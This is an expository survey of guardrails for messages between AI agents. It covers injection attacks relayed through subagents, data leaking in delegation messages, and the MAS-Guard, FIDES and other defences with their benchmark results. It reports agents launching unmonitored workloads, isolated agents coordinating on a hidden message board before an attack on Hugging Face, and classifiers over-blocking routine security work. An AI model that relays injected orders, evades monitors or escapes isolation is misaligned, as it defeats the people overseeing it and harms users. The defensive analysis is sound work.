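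In the earlier wiki example, the orchestrator read the hostile page itself, but a hostile instruction can also reach it through a subagent. For example, a tampered web page might lead a research subagent to report that a private folder has to be made public. If the orchestrator accepts the report, it passes that step to the next subagent as an ordinary order.

ACIArena tests how often such attacks succeed. Its 1,356 cases each pair a harmless job with one of 28 attacks, and it covers six well-known multi-agent systems with one hostile agent in each. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attacks that tried to divert the system from its job succeeded every time in two of the six systems. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time against CAMEL, the most resistant system, but CAMEL completed only 14 percent of the coding tasks even without an attack.

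A ready-made injection detector didn't help against these attacks. In AutoGen, one of the six systems, the attacks succeeded in 92.8 percent of coding cases without the detector and 96.4 percent with it. An and colleagues explain that the attacks rely on trust between agents rather than on tricking a model with unusual phrasing, so a compromised agent's messages can look like harmless ones.

The receiving agent's judgement is also weak protection. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran 300 attacks on multi-agent systems built with ten models, all now old. In one run, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, but deleted them anyway. Instructions hidden in tool results or documents succeeded in 27.4 percent of cases on average when a central orchestrator assigned the work, and in 56.4 percent when agents took turns in a fixed order. A central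 orchestrator seems to help, but Kavathekar and colleagues warn that it is a single point of failure, since an attacker who controls it can misdirect every subagent.

### Messages that carry too much

A message can also be wrong for its receiver when no attacker is involved. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent the user an appointment confirmation with no sensitive data in it, but included the patient's complete medical record in its delegation message to a second agent that only had to verify something.

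Researchers measured how often AI agents leak sensitive data that a task doesn't need, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, half of them without an attacker. Each scenario has a store of sensitive fields and a list of those the task requires. The typical store holds 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Messages between agents leaked at least one unneeded field in 68.8 percent of the multi-agent runs, and final answers did so in 27.2 percent. Overall, 68.9 percent of runs had a leak of some kind, so checking only final answers would have missed about 60 percent of the runs with a leak.

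These figures depend on a strict definition, which counts a field as leaked if it reaches another agent in the same application, even if no outsider sees it. Many developers would call that untidy but not harmful, but privacy laws such as the GDPR require organizations to limit internal sharing, and an attacker could later extract anything a subagent holds. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current agents may share less.

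A harm check would be unlikely to flag the medical record, since hospitals routinely send such records. The message is wrong because a verification agent doesn't need a diagnosis, and a guardrail can detect that only if it has a description of what a verification agent does.

### How MAS-Guard represents and checks a message

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a guardrail system from Oracle that works from such descriptions. It treats everything that happens in an application as a series of events, each with five parts:

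- *e* = (τ, *s*, *r*, *x*, *c*)

Their running example is an application that retrieves statistics about a company's departments and e-mails a summary to a person the user names. An orchestrator delegates the retrieval to a database agent and the e-mail to a notification agent. The second delegation would look roughly like this:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Type of event | Message from one agent to another |
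| *s* | Sender | The orchestrator |
| *r* | Receiver | The notification agent |
| *x* | Payload, the content itself | "E-mail this summary to the head of audit." |
| *c* | Observable context | The conversation so far |

For each event, the system takes into account the earlier events and the application owner's policy, then returns one of four decisions. It can allow the event, let it through with feedback so the agent can correct itself, pause it until the user confirms, or block it. Three groups of checks contribute to the decision.

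The first group of checks runs locally, inside a single agent. One check looks for injected instructions in what the user types, and another looks for them in tool results before the agent reads them. The third checks authorization for tool calls that could change something, and asks for confirmation if a call doesn't fit what the user wanted. All three use Gemma 4, an open model, regardless of which model runs the agent.

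None of the three is built for messages between agents. The authorization check might cover a delegation made through a tool call, but it evaluates the kind of action, and its prompt largely leaves out whether the arguments are correct. In the branch example from earlier sections, the order to delete every matching remote branch is in an argument. The check could easily miss that order because the action itself, starting a subagent, is unobjectionable.

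The second group is deterministic checks, which ordinary software can run without a language model. The developer lists the routes agents may use to communicate and decides what happens on unlisted routes. A rule that forbids a route overrides one that permits it. Deterministic checks also cover a message's format (plain text or a spreadsheet, for example), the abilities an agent may use, such as running code, and some easily recognized content, such as web addresses.

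The third group is semantic, meaning that a language model judges what a message is about. The model relies on charters, in which the developer describes each agent's job and what it may receive and send. A notification agent's charter, for instance, can forbid messages to any recipient the user's task doesn't name. MAS-Guard checks a message against the sender's rules for output and the receiver's rules for input, so a mistake in one charter doesn't necessarily let the message through.

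If the checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies. This makes the outcome predictable and prevents a lenient check from overruling a strict one, but false alarms accumulate. If three checks each wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless events, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 3 percent (1 − 0.99³). Claude Code's auto mode has a second stage that can clear a false alarm from the first, but MAS-Guard has no equivalent.

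If the checks on an event take longer than a set limit (45 seconds in the experiments), MAS-Guard cancels those still running and lets the event through.

MAS-Guard checks the orchestrator's messages like those of any other agent, but the design also depends on trusting the software that carries the messages, which Kachuee and colleagues call the orchestration layer. An attacker who controls that software can route messages around the checks. For opaque agents, whose internal steps are hidden, MAS-Guard can check only inputs and outputs.

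### The database and notification example

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the database, and it is meant to make the application send private records to an outsider. MAS-Guard has several chances to stop this:

1. The database agent runs its query, and the result contains the planted instruction. The local check on tool results can block the result before the agent reads it.
2. If that check fails, the database agent might try to reach the e-mail service directly. The list of routes doesn't allow this, so ordinary software can reject the attempt without interpreting the text.
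3. The database agent might instead send the records to the orchestrator, which is a permitted route. A semantic check can then compare the content with the charters and find private records where there should be department statistics.
4. If the orchestrator tells the notification agent to write to the outsider, the notification agent's charter forbids it, because the user named someone else.
5. When the notification agent calls the e-mail tool, the local authorization check runs. It may well approve, since the user did ask for an e-mail and this check doesn't assess whether the recipient is authorized.

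The fourth step combines a role check with an authorization check. The charter allows only recipients named by the user, and applying that rule requires knowing whom the user named. A role check therefore sometimes requires the user's request.

A guardrail can also disrupt a harmless task in the same application. In one test, a user asked for a list of the departments of the five employees with the highest ID numbers to be e-mailed to the internal audit team. MAS-Guard allowed every step, and the e-mail arrived. Another guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, allowed the database query but blocked the internal message that carried the result, so the audit team received an e-mail saying the data were unavailable.

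### The experiment

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three models as agents. Four of the benchmarks are ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and OmniLeak. OmniLeak uses the database and notification workflow, and they rebuilt it because the original code wasn't available. The other two benchmarks involve only one agent. OverThink plants irrelevant puzzles in retrieved documents to waste the model's effort, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains attacks meant to make an agent use a malicious tool.

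The table shows attack success rates without and with MAS-Guard. Utility is the average score on harmless tasks.

| Agent model | Attack success, all six benchmarks | Attack success, ACIArena | Utility, all six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | 24.0% → 11.0% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30.6% → 4.2% | 40.0% → 7.9% | 50.7% → 50.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 30.9% → 8.8% | 58.1% → 26.6% | 59.0% → 58.4% |

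The drop from 27.1 to 4.8 percent is large, and the agents still completed nearly as many harmless tasks. But the overall figure is weak evidence about messages between agents, because it weights each benchmark by its number of cases, and the two single-agent benchmarks supply 3,594 of the 6,615 attacks. For GPT-5.6 Terra, those two benchmarks account for about 82 percent of the improvement. On the four multi-agent benchmarks together, the same weighting gives a drop from about 14.0 to 5.0 percent, which is still substantial.

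OmniLeak contributes almost nothing to that drop. The attacks on the database workflow almost never worked on GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Glimmer, which had an exposure score of 0.1 percent without a guardrail. Only Grok 4.3 was vulnerable, and MAS-Guard cut its score from 16.3 to 0.1 percent.

The results also depend on the experiment's assumption that users say no whenever a check asks for confirmation. Real users would probably approve more often, like the testers in Anthropic's study who refused few of the dangerous commands. So some of the attacks that MAS-Guard stopped by asking would succeed in practice. The assumption also makes MAS-Guard look worse on harmless tasks, where a real user would often have said yes.

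### Which checks did the work

Kachuee and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-5.6 Terra, switching off parts of the system to find out what each contributes. The ablation is more informative than the overall result. The table gives attack success rates in percent and leaves out OmniLeak, where the rate never exceeded 0.2%.

| Checks switched on | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | ASB (one agent) | OverThink (one agent) | All six |
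|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| Deterministic only | 22.3 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 44.7 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| Local only | 23.8 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Semantic only | 12.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Local and semantic | 12.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The local checks had almost no effect on ACIArena, where attack success was 23.8 percent with them and 24.0 percent with no guardrail. They look for hostile text in user input and tool results, but much of the harm in ACIArena travels in messages between agents. A developer going only by the last column would still choose them, because there they cut attack success from 27.1 to 7.8 percent on their own.

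Adding semantic checks to the local checks halved the attack success rate on ACIArena to 12.0 percent. Semantic checks alone achieved the same rate, so the local checks made no measurable difference there. In the cases that used the MetaGPT system, local checks alone left attack success at 28.7 percent, while local and semantic checks together brought it to zero. On the single-agent benchmarks, by contrast, local checks accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and semantic checks made little or no difference. The study's most useful result for someone deciding whether to screen delegation messages is that a guardrail that works well on user input and tool results can be almost useless on messages between agents.

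Two cases show what the semantic checks add. In an AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that included a social security number and a request to remember it. The local checks allowed the message, but the semantic checks blocked it. In a TAMAS case, an attacker posing as an e-learning director expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The deterministic checks passed the request because its format and the abilities involved were valid, but it went beyond what the charter allowed.

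Semantic checks are also sometimes wrong. In a harmless AgentLeak case, they blocked a request for a document as excessive, although it contained only the fields the task permitted.

Deterministic checks alone lowered the overall rate only from 27.1 to 26.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, so these checks had nothing to reject. The test was also somewhat unfair to these checks, because MAS-Guard let unlisted routes through on ACIArena, whose systems produce many routes that could not be listed in advance. A bank with four agents and a fixed list of routes might benefit more. Still, An and colleagues had found that the pattern of connections is a poor guide to safety. When they kept the connections the same and changed only the agents' roles, an attack that had almost always worked could become largely ineffective.

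### What the charters already contained

The semantic checks succeeded partly because of the information in the charters. Kachuee and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases. The samples didn't overlap with the test cases, and nobody changed the charters after the tests began. But the samples came from the same benchmarks, so the charters could cover the kinds of attack used in the tests. The ACIArena charters prohibit, among other things, disclosing the benchmark's invented private identity, tampering with answers, and passing on malicious instructions.

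The charters in AgentLeak contained even more information. A program filled in a separate charter for each case, using the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden fields. The result of 5.0 percent therefore measures how well MAS-Guard enforces a complete and correct privacy policy, not how well it would enforce the policy a busy developer would actually write.

The local checks had no such advantage. Kachuee and colleagues tuned their prompts on 2,200 samples from other datasets, and the charter for OverThink doesn't restrict topics. The drop from 34.5 to zero on OverThink is therefore fairer evidence than the drop from 24.0 to 12.0 on ACIArena, but it is not evidence about delegation.

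I think a role check should use descriptions of each agent's job, because the developer knows which agents the application has and what they are for. I am less convinced that it should use lists of prohibited content, because the developer won't have samples of real attacks in advance.

Role checks also require agents with distinct jobs. In OpenAI's hosted interface, all agents have the same tools, so a subagent's charter could include little beyond "do what the orchestrator asks", and the order to delete remote branches would pass the check. Role checks are better suited to an application like the one with the database and notification agents, where each agent has one narrow job that rarely changes.

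The study is a preprint, and MAS-Guard's developers ran the tests themselves. They are withholding the exact prompts for the local checks to prevent misuse, which makes the results harder to reproduce. A defence can also work much less well when someone else tests it, as happened with ACI-Sentinel, an earlier defence that trims each agent's output to what the task requires. An and colleagues, who proposed it, found that on coding tasks it cut the success rate of attempts to extract confidential data from AutoGen from 54.0 to 0.2 percent. When Kachuee and colleagues built their own version and ran it on ACIArena with GPT-5.6 Terra, the success rate across all types of attack was 22.5 percent, barely lower than the 24.0 percent without it. It reduced attack success more on the other two models, though less than in the original tests. The models and the mix of cases differed, so neither result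 refutes the other.

### Three other approaches

The MAS-Guard paper compares it with eight other defences, three of which take quite different approaches to the same problem. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Terra. I calculated the third column from the published figures by combining the results for ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and OmniLeak, weighted by number of cases.

| Defence | Attack success, ACIArena | Attack success, four multi-agent benchmarks | Attack success, all six | Utility, all six |
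|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 14.0% | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 11.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.7% | 12.9% | 22.1% | 48.5% |
| AgentDoG | 23.4% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| FIDES | 1.2% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 43.3% |

LlamaFirewall is an open-source system that combines a detector for injected instructions, a check on whether the agent is still pursuing its task, and a scanner for unsafe code. It reduced attack success on ASB from 44.6 to 19.6 percent, but attack success on ACIArena was 22.7 percent, within the margin of error of the result without a guardrail. With Grok 4.3, it made no difference on ACIArena. This fits the ablation, because LlamaFirewall had no description of the agents' roles.

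AgentDoG, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, judges whole traces, also called trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether the agent behaved unsafely at any point in the trace, because an agent can do something harmful halfway through and still finish with a harmless answer. A check on the last message alone would miss this. Claude Code's return check reads a subagent's whole history when the subagent finishes, for the same reason.

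AgentDoG did badly as a guardrail that has to decide while the agents are still working. It cut utility roughly in half and barely changed results on ACIArena. In one harmless case, it blocked a web search for the Zodiac killer's name, and the agent gave no answer. Pham and colleagues found AgentDoG the best of the guards they tested on finished traces, so the problem may be using it on unfinished ones. Much of the evidence is missing from an unfinished trace, as is always the case when a task is first delegated.

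FIDES restricts where untrusted data can go, without trying to recognize hostile text. It stores tool results and messages from other agents in a separate memory and gives the planning model only a reference to each, such as a label for "the query result". The model can decide to send the query result to the audit team without reading it. Software replaces the reference with the real content only when a tool runs or the final answer goes out. When the content needs to be summarized or rewritten, a separate model call without tools does it. When the plan depends on the content, the planning model receives only a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. An instruction hidden in a report therefore has almost no way to influence the next delegation message.

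FIDES had an attack success rate of 1.2 percent on ACIArena, far lower than any other defence. Kachuee and colleagues count it as failing overall because its utility of 43.3 percent is below their threshold of 47.9 percent, the lower end of the margin of error for agents without a guardrail. But nearly all of that loss comes from OverThink, where a single agent has to read retrieved documents to answer questions. Its accuracy there fell from 81.3 to 49.1 percent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, FIDES met the utility threshold on each of the four multi-agent benchmarks, and its combined attack success rate was 1.4 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for MAS-Guard. With the other two models, its combined rate was also lower than MAS-Guard's, but its utility on OmniLeak fell below the threshold.

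On TAMAS, FIDES did no better than having no guardrail with GPT-5.6 Terra, and with Muse Glimmer attack success was higher with FIDES (23.9 percent) than without it (15.2 percent). On ASB, attack success with FIDES was 39.3 percent. Both benchmarks include attacks placed directly in the user's request, which FIDES passes to the planning model as trusted text. MAS-Guard's local checks examine user input, so combining the two systems might stop attacks that either one misses alone, but Kachuee and colleagues report no test of the combination.

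## Messages a guardrail cannot read

A guardrail can't check a delegation message without its text, and some systems never give the developer that text. In OpenAI's hosted multi-agent mode, for example, the developer's program receives each delegated task only in encrypted form, so it can't read the task, though it can store the record of the delegation and send it back with the next request.

The rest of the record is readable. In the branch example it would look roughly like this, going by OpenAI's description of the format:

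| Part of the record | What the developer's program receives |
|---|---|
| Action | `spawn_agent` |
| Agent that took the action | `/root` |
| Label of the subagent | `branch_cleanup` |
| Earlier conversation passed on | `none` |
| Delegation message | Encrypted text |
| The subagent's calls to the developer's own tools | Readable, with the subagent's name |
| Return message | Readable sender and recipient, encrypted text |
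| Final answer to the user | Readable |

From this record, a program can count the subagents and tell which agent started each one. It can also tell that the subagent received none of the conversation, which is a reason to watch its actions more closely. But a harm check has no text to classify, an authorization check has nothing to compare with the user's request, and a role check can confirm only that the orchestrator may write to this subagent. The label is too vague to replace the missing text, because `branch_cleanup` could describe an order to list old branches or to delete them.

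The hosted mode doesn't support summaries of the model's reasoning, which might have explained the delegation. OpenAI's sample program prints text that subagents write while they work, so a developer may be able to infer the task, but only after the subagent has started.

When a subagent calls one of the developer's own functions, the developer's program still runs the call, so it can first compare the call with what the user wrote. It can't do this for tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search.

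In OpenAI's Agents API, the text agents exchange can be plain or encrypted, according to OpenAI's reference. A guardrail there has to handle both, and it should report an encrypted message as unchecked. Otherwise it may pass the message because it found no text to flag.

### Codex since June 2026

Developers noticed the encryption mainly in Codex, because it used to save each delegated task as plain text in the session history on their computers. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, reports that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI merged a change that encrypts the text of `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task`. The change shipped three days later, but it affected far more people from 14 July, when a new version made the encrypted protocol the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. On the same day, OpenAI also removed the task text from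 the list of running agents (Vaughan, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*).

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of that generation, kept the older protocol, which leaves tasks readable. Vaughan lists GPT-5.5 as forced onto the encrypted protocol, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently switched it back to the older one.

For the encrypted models, the session history now has an unreadable string in one field and nothing in the field that used to hold the task. A local guardrail written for the old format would send its classifier empty text, and the classifier would probably find nothing wrong. Several developers also reported that subagents failed to start work because the system couldn't decrypt their task, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

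The main objection is that unreadable messages make it harder to find out what went wrong. If 41 remote branches disappear, the programmer can see the command that deleted them, but can't tell whether the orchestrator ordered the deletion or the subagent misread a more careful order. The programmer therefore doesn't know whether to give the orchestrator clearer instructions or write a better description of the subagent's job. Vaughan adds that a security team can no longer check whether an orchestrator put a password or a customer's data in a task. The French article *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées* quotes a developer who feared that if only providers can audit agents, only companies will end up with access to them.

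Losing the ability to read delegated tasks affects automatic checks all the time, because a program could have read every task. It affects people mostly after an accident, since few of them read every task while an agent is working.

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems from December 2027, and Vaughan also argues that a log with unreadable tasks may not meet this requirement. But Vaughan acknowledges that whether a coding agent counts as high-risk depends on what a company uses it for. The argument is therefore stronger for a maker of medical devices than for the programmer with too many branches. It also assumes that the logs must include the wording of messages between agents.

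### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June, a developer opened issue 28058 on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's source code. The issue, *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), reports that encrypted messages have removed the readable record of delegated tasks. Vaughan identifies the developer as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat.

Remizov proposes that OpenAI keep encrypting the messages subagents receive, but that Codex also save a readable copy of each one in the local history and in the other records developers use to trace a run. This would cover first tasks, later tasks and notes between agents. Remizov has also built a modified version of Codex with three settings: encrypted, encrypted with an audit copy, and plain text. This version limits each copy to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English.

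The value of the copy depends on who makes it. According to Vaughan, the program on the developer's computer handles only the encrypted message. Either OpenAI's servers must copy the text before encrypting it, or the orchestrator must write the task again in a readable field. If the orchestrator does this, the two versions may not agree. It might order the subagent to "delete every remote branch whose name starts with 'feature/'" and, without intending to deceive, record this as "clean up feature branches". A guardrail that read only the record would miss the deletion. A copy made by the servers wouldn't have this weakness.

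The guardrail must also read the copy in time to stop the message. In Codex, the local program passes the encrypted message from the orchestrator to the subagent, so it could hold the message until a guardrail had read the copy. In the hosted mode, OpenAI's servers start the subagent. A copy would help a developer investigate afterwards, but a guardrail couldn't use it to block the message unless OpenAI also made the subagent wait for approval.

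OpenAI has not adopted the proposal, as far as its public statements show. Vaughan reports, second-hand, that an OpenAI contributor declined the change because the protocol was still under development. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) writes that the issue was open on 27 July and had received no official response. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide to the hosted mode, which by then covered GPT-6.2 models, still described messages between agents as encrypted.

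OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it encrypts these messages, so the suggested motives are conjecture. Many developers suspect that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. Messages in which a strong model divides up a job would be useful training data. The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI's interface already encrypts intermediate results so that a program can send them back later without OpenAI storing them in plain text.

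Avoiding storage on OpenAI's servers is no reason to hide a task from the developer whose job it is part of. OpenAI's sample code does fit the privacy explanation, since it turns storage off and sends back the whole history, including encrypted items, with every request. But a program could send back plain text just as easily, as it does with the user's own messages.

OpenAI's motive affects how likely it is to accept the proposal. A readable copy would undo the protection if OpenAI is trying to keep others from imitating its models, but if it is protecting customers' privacy, it would lose very little by allowing a copy on the customer's own computer.

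Encryption can protect messages between agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends it for agents that communicate through queues, where an outsider might otherwise read or forge a message. AWS advises using a separate set of keys for each trust zone (a group of components that trust one another). An organization that manages its own keys can give one to its guardrail, which then reads each message before the subagent does, but a developer who uses Codex has no key to give.

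### What OpenAI could screen and what it says it screens

The subagent is a language model and needs the task in readable form, so OpenAI's servers have to decrypt the message before the subagent can start. OpenAI could run any check on the message at that point. In the hosted mode, the servers also process the user's request and the orchestrator's whole conversation, which an authorization check needs. OpenAI is therefore in a better position than any developer to screen these messages.

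OpenAI has not said that it does so, only that it monitors for policy violations and that Auto-review in Codex judges proposed actions. Even inside OpenAI, monitoring has had gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company found several cases in which a monitored agent launched new, unmonitored workloads.

Developers can't settle by testing whether a classifier reads delegated tasks. Suppose a developer runs a job whose delegated task should trigger a classifier. If the job stops, the orchestrator may have refused to delegate the task, the subagent may have refused to do it, or a classifier may have blocked it. If the job goes through, the classifier may have read the task and found it acceptable, or it may never have read the task. Without the text of the task or a notice from OpenAI, the developer can't easily tell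 these cases apart.

A developer can verify limits on what the subagent can do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how Codex restricts the files and networks that a command can reach. With the standard settings for a code project, commands can change files in the project but not in its `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, and they have no network access. These limits apply regardless of the message that led to the command. In the branch example, a command to delete branches on the shared server would fail because it couldn't reach the server, even if the encrypted task explicitly called for the deletion.

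The sandbox doesn't check whether the user wanted an action, though. A programmer who opens the network so that Codex can publish finished work may also let the deletion through. Under the standard settings, commands can also read most files on the computer, including some that contain passwords, and can damage anything in the project that they're allowed to change. OpenAI lets companies set rules for particular commands, such as always allowing a read-only look at proposed code changes, and administrators can enforce requirements that users cannot override. Such rules depend only on the command, so encrypting the task doesn't weaken them.

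Developers who want to screen the wording of a task have to avoid the encrypted protocol. They can use Luna, although it is a weaker model. They can also, as Vaughan suggests, run each agent as a separate Codex session and have their own program pass the task between sessions as an ordinary file, which any guardrail can read. Vaughan also suggests a script that records the task just before Codex starts the subagent, but this is less promising. He concedes that the script may receive only the encrypted text, and it will if OpenAI's servers encrypt the task before Codex gets it.

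### Agents that another company runs

With an opaque agent, the developer can read the order sent to it but can't see how it carries the order out. Suppose a company's orchestrator sends a code-maintenance agent, run by another firm, the task "Remove the branches we no longer need", and the reply is "Repository tidied." A guardrail can check both messages, which are in plain text, but not how the agent decided which branches to remove, or whether it passed the job to a subagent of its own or to a third firm. OpenAI's hosted mode instead hides the order from the developer but shows many of the actions.

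The company can therefore check an opaque agent only at its boundary, and the outgoing message deserves the strictest check. An ordinary subagent that receives too much data may keep it within the application, but the company can't retrieve data it has sent to another firm. Before sending the message, the company still has the user's request, so it can test whether the user wanted the job done and whether the message includes anything the other firm doesn't need.

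A guardrail can screen the reply for hostile instructions, as it can any return message, but it can't confirm a factual claim from the text alone. If the reply states that the agent removed only finished branches, the company has to check the repository.

The outside agent also has to do this job through systems the company controls. The server that holds the branches can refuse deletions from the agent's account, allow only a few a day, or keep a backup. These controls work without any information about the agent's reasoning or its subagents, but they don't cover work done outside the company's systems. If the outside agent's job is to write to customers from its own mail service, the company must rely on the check before delegation and on its contract with the other firm.

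### Messages outside the declared channels

A guardrail can read only the messages sent through channels it was built to monitor. MAS-Guard, for example, depends on trusting the software that carries the messages, and the other systems described so far also rely on agents communicating through tool calls, handoffs or some other route that the developer set up.

In July 2026 that assumption failed on a large scale. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with data from OpenAI and reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Of these agents, 700 later joined the attack. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety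 organization that also investigated, more than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message and together sent over a thousand messages.

The agents were supposed to work alone, and no orchestrator had assigned them to a common job, so a guardrail on the call that starts a subagent would have had nothing to check. Likewise, in the hypothetical job with 20 items, a developer could attach guardrails to all 20 and still miss any text that agents exchanged by another route.

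A message on such a board can influence its reader as a delegated task does, but it lacks most of what a guardrail uses to judge a delegated task. It doesn't claim to carry out a user request, and nothing describes what the sender and receiver may say to each other. The sender can sign with any name, because no trusted software attaches the name.

Violations are easier to detect, however, when agents should have no contact at all, because any sign of contact is a violation and a program can raise an alarm without deciding whether the content is harmful. The program has to read what each agent does with its tools, since agents use them to post and read messages, and compare the records of agents that officially have no connection. The sequential monitors described earlier would need to be extended to do this, because they follow one job at a time.

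The agents were in a security test, not working as subagents in a product, and Redwood Research found that many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. A single incident under these unusual conditions can't show how often agents would find such a channel during ordinary work. But OpenAI's isolation failed even though OpenAI ran both the models and the computers they worked on. Most developers control neither the model nor its servers, so they have less reason to assume that the messages they can see are the only ones.

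## What it costs to screen every message

A guardrail can make a mistake each time it checks a message. A long job may pass through dozens of checks, so even a small false-positive rate can interrupt many harmless jobs. The checks also take time and use tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless job passes through *n* checks, each with a false-positive rate *p*, and their errors are independent. The chance that every check stays quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

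- chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic does not publish a separate false-positive rate for delegation messages, so the table uses the two rates Anthropic measured on tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode. Those rates were 0.4 percent for the classifier's two stages combined and 8.5 percent for the first stage alone.

| Checks in the job | At least one false alarm, *p* = 0.4% | At least one false alarm, *p* = 8.5% |
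|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 83% |
| 100 | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The hypothetical job with 20 items had three delegation messages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per item, checking the other 17 items gives a 6.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and adding the delegation messages raises it to 7.7 percent. Most of the false alarms in such a job would come from the subagents' tool calls, because there are more of them. These figures assume that the borrowed rate applies to delegation messages, but a classifier might flag those more often because they are often vaguer than commands.

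Real errors aren't independent either. A classifier that wrongly flags a security engineer's first command will probably flag the next one too. The average is still 0.4 false alarms per 100 checks at the lower rate, but they are concentrated in fewer jobs. If false alarms always came in groups of four, only about 10 percent of jobs with 100 checks would have any, instead of 33 percent, but each of those jobs would have at least four. A few users would get so many false alarms that they'd find the classifier unusable, while most would hardly notice it.

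### Why most alarms may be false

Nobody has published how often delegation messages are harmful, so assume one in 10,000. A check with auto mode's error rates has an 83 percent chance of catching that one message, and it also flags about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones:

- share of alarms that are correct = 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 40) ≈ 2%

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of harmful messages. It would be about 17 percent if one message in 1,000 were harmful, and about 68 percent if one in 100 were. Half of the alarms would be correct if roughly one message in 210 were harmful.

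Orders that go somewhat beyond the user's request are probably much more common than orders to help build a weapon. At the same false-positive rate, most alarms from an authorization check could therefore be useful, while almost all alarms from a weapons check would be false. A provider may still accept those false alarms because missing a single weapons order could be catastrophic.

### Legitimate work on Claude Fable 5

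Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms from the classifiers on its servers. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

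This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes justified fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If 5 percent of sessions had a fallback and each session had 50 independent requests, about 0.1 percent of requests would trigger one. At that rate, about 40 percent of sessions with 500 requests would have a fallback. These session lengths are invented, but an orchestrator with several subagents makes far more requests than a person in a chat, so an average over all sessions may understate the share of orchestrator sessions that have a fallback.

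The average also hides large differences between fields. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later included incident response and log analysis in a list of what its cyber classifiers should allow, so at least part of what Lee described was a false positive by the company's standard.

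Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic withdrew the model in June after a report of a way around the safeguards prompted the US government to impose export controls. It brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the kind of work coding subagents do most.

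Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor released in September produces 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and Claude Code users can expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the cybersecurity improvement comes from Anthropic now allowing the model to search for software vulnerabilities. All these percentages are Anthropic's own, and it hasn't disclosed the starting rates, so they don't show how many false alarms remain. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that its cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

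False alarms can drive away a provider's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

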